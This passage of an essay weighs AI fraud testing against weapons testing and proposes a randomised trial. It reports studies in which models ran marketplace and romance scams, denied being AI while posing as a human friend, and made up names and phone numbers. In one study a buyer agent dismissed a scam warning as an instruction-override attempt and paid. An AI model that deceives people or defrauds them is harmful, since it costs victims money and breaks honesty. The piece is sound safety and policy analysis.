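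### Safeguards that don't depend on intent

Safeguards against weapons misuse can often work by making the model refuse. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. Its scores ranged from 0% to 59% without safeguards, but were 0% on every stage with them because it refused to answer. Refusal works less well for fraud because criminal requests look much like honest ones.

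Squire's results suggest another kind of safeguard. When Opus required payment on delivery, it protected the buyer without deciding whether its user was a criminal. This would have kept a scammer from getting any money, though it might have slightly inconvenienced an honest seller. A developer could train models to protect strangers this way in other situations where they might lose money, and an inexpensive test could show whether the training had worked.

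Gressel and colleagues gave three models from 2025 or earlier the persona of a human friend, then asked each one five versions of "are you an AI?", 20 times per version. None admitted it in any of the 300 attempts. If models always told the truth when someone sincerely wanted to know, someone chatting with an AI posing as a receptionist could find out by asking. This wouldn't stop a human scammer who copies replies from ChatGPT, because the scammer could delete the admission.

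Even a direct warning doesn't always help if the other party is also an AI. In Squire's study, Muse Spark sometimes dropped its role as the seller and warned the buyer about the scam. The buyer, played by the same model, occasionally dismissed the warning as a malicious attempt to change its instructions. In one conversation, the seller then went back to the scam and the buyer paid. This may become a practical problem as people send AI agents to shop for them. *ScamWorld* (2026) tests such agents on fraudulent websites and reports that English-language sites deceived them 25% of the time, compared with 15% to 22% for other languages, mostly because investment scams were more common among the English sites.

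### When scammers can use another model

Open-weight models reduce the value of a fraud test more than anything else. In Squire's study, buyers paid in 544 of the 720 conversations with the six open-weight models (76%) and in 193 of the 480 with the four closed ones (40%). If all four closed models had refused, as Grok did, a scammer could have switched to DeepSeek or Qwen and paid less than half a cent per successful sale. Romance scams are harder to run, but in Francis and colleagues' experiment, all the attempts that reached the final stage came from open-weight models.

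Closed models' safeguards may still be useful. The scam gangs in Gressel and colleagues' later interviews used ChatGPT, although open-weight models were already available. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better messages, or was just familiar and convenient. Hughes and colleagues' forum study suggests that small inconveniences put off many less skilled criminals. Research could measure how many scammers would switch to open-weight models if closed models refused to help, and how much worse they would do afterwards, but nobody seems to have done this.

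People can also use open-weight models through commercial hosting companies, as Squire did, and a host can watch for suspicious accounts much as OpenAI does. But if a gang runs its own copy, no one else can control how it is used. Tests before release matter more for open-weight models, because the developer has no later chance to change the version that people download. Even so, anyone with enough skill can retrain the model afterwards, as happened with the two stripped models that Mai and colleagues tested.

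The same problem applies to weapons, but using the best model may matter more for difficult biology than for a scammer's small talk, where a year-old model works almost as well.

### Who would do something about it

Others are often better placed to stop a fraud than the company that makes the model. A marketplace that held the buyer's money until delivery would defeat the patio furniture scam, whoever wrote the messages. Buyers can protect themselves by refusing to pay in advance. A name and phone number are not reliable reassurance, since several models made these up.

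Banks and police may have more influence over large scams. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) argues for attacking the infrastructure that scams depend on, particularly the mule accounts that stolen money passes through. It describes AI agents that pose as victims to get scammers to reveal the details of these accounts. Scammers usually reveal them late in a conversation, so an agent must stay convincing for a long time, but a bank that receives the details may be able to freeze the account. If mules are still scarce, losing an account could hurt a gang more than losing access to a chatbot.

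AI can also help train potential victims. *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, 2026) compared simulated scams with official written advice in a controlled study of 846 Chinese undergraduates. The simulations raised awareness of fraud significantly more than the written advice (p = 0.026). However, greater awareness may not prevent losses, and the students were much younger than the people who tend to lose the most money.

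Tests of models could be more useful to these other organisations than to developers. A bank might change its warnings if it knew that AI sellers could supply a plausible identity on request, and a dating site might look for accounts that hold an implausible number of conversations. But none of the fraud tests came with an arrangement for any bank or platform to act on the findings, although police did help to design Mai and colleagues' test.

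For weapons, the developer's own safeguards are more valuable, even if they are imperfect, because no bank can reverse the release of a virus.

### What each side can say in reply

People who want weapons tested first can accept all the fraud results and still argue that a company learns little it can act on from another test showing that a chatbot will hold a conversation, whereas a weapons test can lead to filters, restricted access or a delay. They can also defend repeated testing where companies already have safeguards. Companies adopted those safeguards largely because of worrying results from earlier tests, and someone needs to check that they still work on each new model. This argument is strongest for testing safeguards and weakest for adding more biology quizzes that are already too easy for models.

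Advocates of fraud testing can point out that running Squire's test on every new model would cost far less than a single laboratory trial, so it needn't take anything away from work on weapons. They can also point out that Grok refused every time and Opus usually protected the buyer, so developers evidently can build models that behave better than DeepSeek or GLM did. Publishing the scores might embarrass some developers into improving their models. It might also tell scammers which models to use, though they could find that out on their own for a few dollars.

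Sceptics who think AI is not the main obstacle can reply that even if every closed model scored perfectly, scammers would still have plenty of alternatives. They would rather test defences, such as whether a bank's agent can recognise a fraudulent caller or whether DNA manufacturers notice a dangerous order, because a successful defence works whether or not criminals use AI, and whichever model they use. But sceptics still need evidence about where the bottleneck is. If persuasion now takes so little labour that gangs are moving staff into recruiting mules, defences around cash-out will come under more pressure, and tests of AI labour could give banks some warning.

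### The trial nobody seems to have run

None of these studies measures how much more money a person can take with AI than without it. The obvious way to measure this is a randomised trial in which novices run a simulated scam, comparable to Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial for biology. No such trial appears to have been published. Yuan studied potential victims, and Gressel and colleagues compared a human against an AI but had no group of humans who used AI. Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment comes closest, because it included AI-generated emails that a human had checked. But researchers and experts, not novices, produced the emails, and the experiment measured clicks rather than money taken.

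In a useful trial, researchers might recruit people with no experience of fraud and randomly divide them into groups. One group would have a search engine, a translation program and a written script. Another would also have a leading chatbot without safeguards, and a third would have a free open-weight model that criminals can already download. Each group, and the leading chatbot running by itself, would try to get money from volunteers who had agreed some months earlier to take part in research involving deception. The money would be cash that the researchers had given the volunteers for the trial.

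Participants would need to be allowed to hold as many conversations as they could manage. The main result should be the total money taken per participant, with separate figures for the number of people approached, the share who paid and the average payment.

The separate figures would help developers choose between remedies. If AI mainly let people approach more targets, developers could limit or investigate accounts with very many parallel conversations. If it mainly raised the share of targets who paid, training models to protect the other party would be more promising. If people with the free open-weight model took about as much money as people with the leading chatbot, safeguards on the leading chatbot would prevent very little fraud, and its developer would have good reason to spend its testing budget on something else.

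The trial would have to be fairly large, because some people are much better at deception than others. If participants without AI got an average of ten payments each, with a standard deviation of eight, a trial with about 40 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 250 per group. If each participant approached 100 volunteers, three groups of 250 would need 75,000 volunteers, which is probably unaffordable. A first trial would therefore have to look only for large effects.

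The trial would also raise ethical problems, because it would give some people practice at cheating others and might upset volunteers when they learned that a friendly stranger had lied to them. A short marketplace or investment scam would be easier to justify than a fake romance, but less informative about romance-baiting, where AI may save the most labour. And since the money would belong to the researchers and never pass through a mule account, the trial couldn't show whether a gang that persuaded twice as many people could collect the money from them.
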